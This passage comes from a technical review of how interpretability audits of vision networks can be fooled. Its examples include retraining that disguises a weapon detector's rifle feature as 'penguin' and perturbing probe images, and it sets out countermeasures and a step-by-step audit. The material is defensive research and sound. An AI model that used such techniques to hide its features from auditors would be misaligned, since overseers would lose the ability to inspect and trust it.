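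Their solution uses SigLIP to estimate which photographs show the concept. The program samples a photograph more often if its activation and its estimated fit are both far from average, and then gives it less weight to correct for the oversampling. To handle raters' mistakes, it combines SigLIP's estimate with their ratings by Bayes' rule, so one careless answer about an unlikely photograph counts for little. With 90 photographs and two raters, the cost fell to $0.72 per label.

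They used this to compare five methods on 200 neurons, half from a ResNet-50 and half from a vision transformer. The average correlation was 0.195 for Linear Explanations, 0.160 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.125 for MAIA, 0.122 for INVERT and 0.120 for Describe-and-Dissect. Linear Explanations did best even though it was limited to one concept per neuron in this test, probably because it was the only method designed to explain all activations. The methods that use large language models did worse partly because they focus on the top images and give overly specific labels. Oikarinen and colleagues think those methods might do better on SAE features, whose activations are easier to summarize from the top images.

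These scores can be compared only within a single study. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.19 on the last layer of a ResNet-50 in an automated version of the test, while Zaigrajew and colleagues reported 0.033 for a very similar test.

A method that uses the whole range still depends on the describer. Linear Explanations can get its concept estimates from SigLIP, and the rating procedure uses SigLIP twice, so an attacker who fools SigLIP can influence both the estimates and the ratings. When Oikarinen and colleagues recalculated the scores without SigLIP's estimates in the final step, Linear Explanations still came first in both networks, although SigLIP had helped to choose the photographs.

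Sampling the whole range of a feature's responses also doesn't help if the attacker has changed its response to many photographs. Nanfack and colleagues' first attack reordered nearly a quarter of image pairs. After such a change, a label for the whole range may correctly describe the altered feature, but it would not reveal where the old function had gone.

### Keeping the probe images private

If an auditor keeps their images private, an attacker can't perturb them or leave out inconvenient ones. This blocks Srivastava and colleagues' attack, and it also stops a developer from trying several public image collections and reporting the most flattering label.

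Keeping the photographs secret is much less useful against retraining. On photographs not used in the attacks, Nanfack and colleagues removed the old top images less thoroughly, but the goldfish images they inserted still ranked near the top.

A private image collection should differ from the public ones in content, not just in its specific files, because the general content of a secret random sample from ImageNet is easy to predict. It also needs to be large enough to include rare concepts. If a concept appears in one of every 1,000 relevant images, the auditor needs about 3,000 relevant images for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once.

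The collection also becomes less reliable as the auditor reuses it. If the auditor reports the labels and the developer retrains and resubmits the network, the developer can keep whichever changes improve the report. After several rounds, the labels fit the private collection better than they fit new images, even though the developer has never seen the collection. An auditor should keep some images for a final check and not report those results until the developer has finished changing the network.

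### When several describers agree

Agreement between describers is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an attack fools each of three describers 20 percent of the time. It fools all three at once 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their failures are independent, but 20 percent of the time if the same altered images fool all of them. The middle row of the table assumes that half of each describer's failures come from images that fool all three and that the remaining failures are independent.

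| Relationship between failures | All three fooled | At least two fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Half of them shared | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% |

Once shared failures are common, they account for most of the errors. The table also shows why an auditor who relies on agreement should require all three describers to match. Even when failures are independent, a majority vote is wrong in up to 10.4 percent of cases. The rate could be lower because two fooled describers would not always produce the same wrong label.

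In Zhang and colleagues' transfer experiments, comparing ImageBind with AudioCLIP would nearly always have exposed images built with one open CLIP model, but only rarely those built with two. An attacker who expects the comparison can therefore prepare for it by building images with a second model, and the two labels then no longer serve as independent checks.

Describers with different names can share components. LLaVA and CLIP-Dissect can use the same image encoder, and several methods rely on some version of Stable Diffusion. A better combination might be a CLIP-type describer, a method such as LINE that never interprets photographs, and a person. Even these three could agree on a false label if the target network's own responses are misleading.

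Describers also often disagree without an attack. If three describers each gave the correct label 67 percent of the time, independently, all three would be right only 30 percent of the time. An auditor therefore can't treat every mismatch as tampering, and should test the competing labels on new photographs instead of choosing the majority label.

### Labels based on what a feature does

Another approach labels a feature by its effect on the network's output, as in Gandelsman and colleagues' word lists for CLIP neurons. In Bareeva and colleagues' weapon detector, the synthetic image for the rifle direction showed a penguin after retraining. An effect-based label would instead indicate that the direction pushes the detector toward "no weapon".

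Such labels could expose a disguise because the retraining attacks are designed to keep the network's outputs the same. If a feature was important to an output before the attack, something in the network must still make its contribution afterward. That may be a different feature, though, because the attacks aren't designed to preserve each feature's contribution.

Effect-based labels are also harder to score. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that their own test covers only how inputs affect a feature, and that labels for the feature's effects need a different kind of evaluation. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) includes a useful control. It compares the effect of switching off neurons that supposedly make a model hallucinate (produce false statements) with that of switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers. Without this comparison, a researcher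 might mistake general damage to the network for a specific effect.

The same study repeats the selection of neurons on at least five resampled training sets. It measures the overlap between lists as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, and treats an average below 0.7 as a warning. Two lists of ten neurons with eight in common would fall below that threshold, with an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. The study also checks for unselected neurons that have a correlation above 0.7 with a selected one. In a manipulated network, these near-duplicates would be natural places to look for a function that has moved to another neuron.

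These controls were not designed with an attacker in mind. A developer could make a feature's effect depend on the type of image, so that the feature looks harmless on the images an auditor is likely to use. A large intervention can also activate a pathway that normal images never use, as in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Yan and colleagues treat labeling as machine learning in reverse, since it means searching for a concept that matches a given part of a network rather than a network that matches given concepts. Results about how well a trained model works on new data can therefore be adapted to labels.

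Their simplest case scores a label by accuracy, the share of images on which the feature is active exactly when the concept is present. With N probe images and M candidate labels, the measured accuracy of every candidate is within

r = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2N) )

of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 50,000 images, 20,000 words and a δ of 0.05, r is about 0.012. The chosen label's true accuracy is then at most 0.023 below that of the best candidate.

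This guarantee is not very informative for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the 50 photographs of one class, out of 50,000 in total. The correct label has an accuracy of 1, but a label that fits no image has an accuracy of 0.999, so the guarantee can't distinguish them. AUROC separates the two much better, but its margin of error, r, also depends on how common the concept is. In this example, r rises to 0.37, too large to be useful. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, AUROC and recall were likewise much less reliable for a concept present in 0.1 percent of images.

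A second guarantee gives a minimum probability that the right label is in the set of labels that together account for at least 95 of 100 resampling runs. It holds only if the right label is on the candidate list and its true score beats every other label's by some margin Δ. Anyone who controls the list can violate the first condition by deleting the right label.

An attacker can undermine the second condition by reducing the margin. With accuracy as the score, the chance of choosing a wrong label in one run is at most

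p = 2M · exp(−NΔ²/2)

For the same numbers of images and words, a margin of 0.03 gives a p of about 7 in a million. At a margin of 0.02, the formula gives 1.8. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the proof then doesn't guarantee that the correct label comes first, although it still may. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although all of them reuse one probe set.

A guarantee against tampering would need a different design. An auditor could divide the probe set into 100 separate groups, label the feature using each group, and take the most common label. Altering one image can change only one group's vote. If 80 groups yield "bus" and 12 yield "truck", the attacker must alter at least 34 images to produce a tie. But Srivastava and colleagues altered 2,532 images to turn "bus" into "bed", far more than this guarantee would cover. It also wouldn't protect against a retrained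 network.

### Auditing one suspicious feature

Suppose an auditor receives a weapon detector whose activations they can read and change, along with a report that labels one of the detector's features "penguin". The auditor is suspicious because the feature seems to affect the detector's decisions.

1. **Fix the network and collect private images.** The auditor keeps a copy of the network that the developer can't change, and gathers new photographs of the scenes it will process, along with pictures of penguins and many kinds of weapons. This rules out tampered or hand-picked probe images. It doesn't rule out earlier retraining, or a response to something missing from the collection.

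2. **Check the whole activation range.** The auditor looks at photographs with high, middle and low activations and measures how well the feature separates penguins from everything else, then does the same for each kind of weapon. The disguise in Bareeva and colleagues' experiment would have failed here, because the feature still detected assault rifles and had only a slight preference for penguins. If "penguin" passes, the auditor can rule out a disguise that affects only the top or synthetic images. A rare second meaning could still be missing from the sample.

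3. **Relabel with unrelated describers.** The auditor records the activations once and gives them to several describers, including one with a robust encoder, and repeats the test with any writing blurred. LINE runs separately on its own pictures. If all the labels agree, a mistake peculiar to one describer is unlikely. An attack that transfers to all of them is still possible, and so is a network that responds misleadingly to every test image.

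4. **Edit the photographs.** The auditor removes the supposed concept from some photographs and, as a control, removes something else of similar size from the same ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried such removals with an automatic image editor. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the matching neuron to almost zero. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed the image's resolution, which may itself lower activations, so someone has to inspect the results. A large drop that the control doesn't show rules out a mere coincidence in those photographs. It doesn't show that the feature responds to nothing else.

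5. **Compare synthetic images.** The auditor computes them from several starting points, with and without pruning, and compares them with the photographs from step 2. A mismatch is a reason to investigate further. A match doesn't rule out an attack that changed both kinds of image and survives pruning.

6. **Switch the feature off.** The auditor records how the detector's decisions change, and repeats this with random features from the same layer. If switching off "penguin" changes the decisions about rifles far more than the random features do, it matters for rifles, whatever its label. If nothing changes, the auditor can rule out only that the detector depends on this one feature for the images tested. Other features may do the same job.

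7. **Test the detector directly.** The auditor checks its decisions on every kind of weapon in the private collection and fits a new probe for any kind it misses. This test would have revealed the flaw in Bareeva and colleagues' detector without any labels. If the probe can still recognize the missed weapons, the network represents them but doesn't use the information correctly. Good results rule out a general failure on the kinds of weapon tested, but not on a kind that the auditor didn't think to include.
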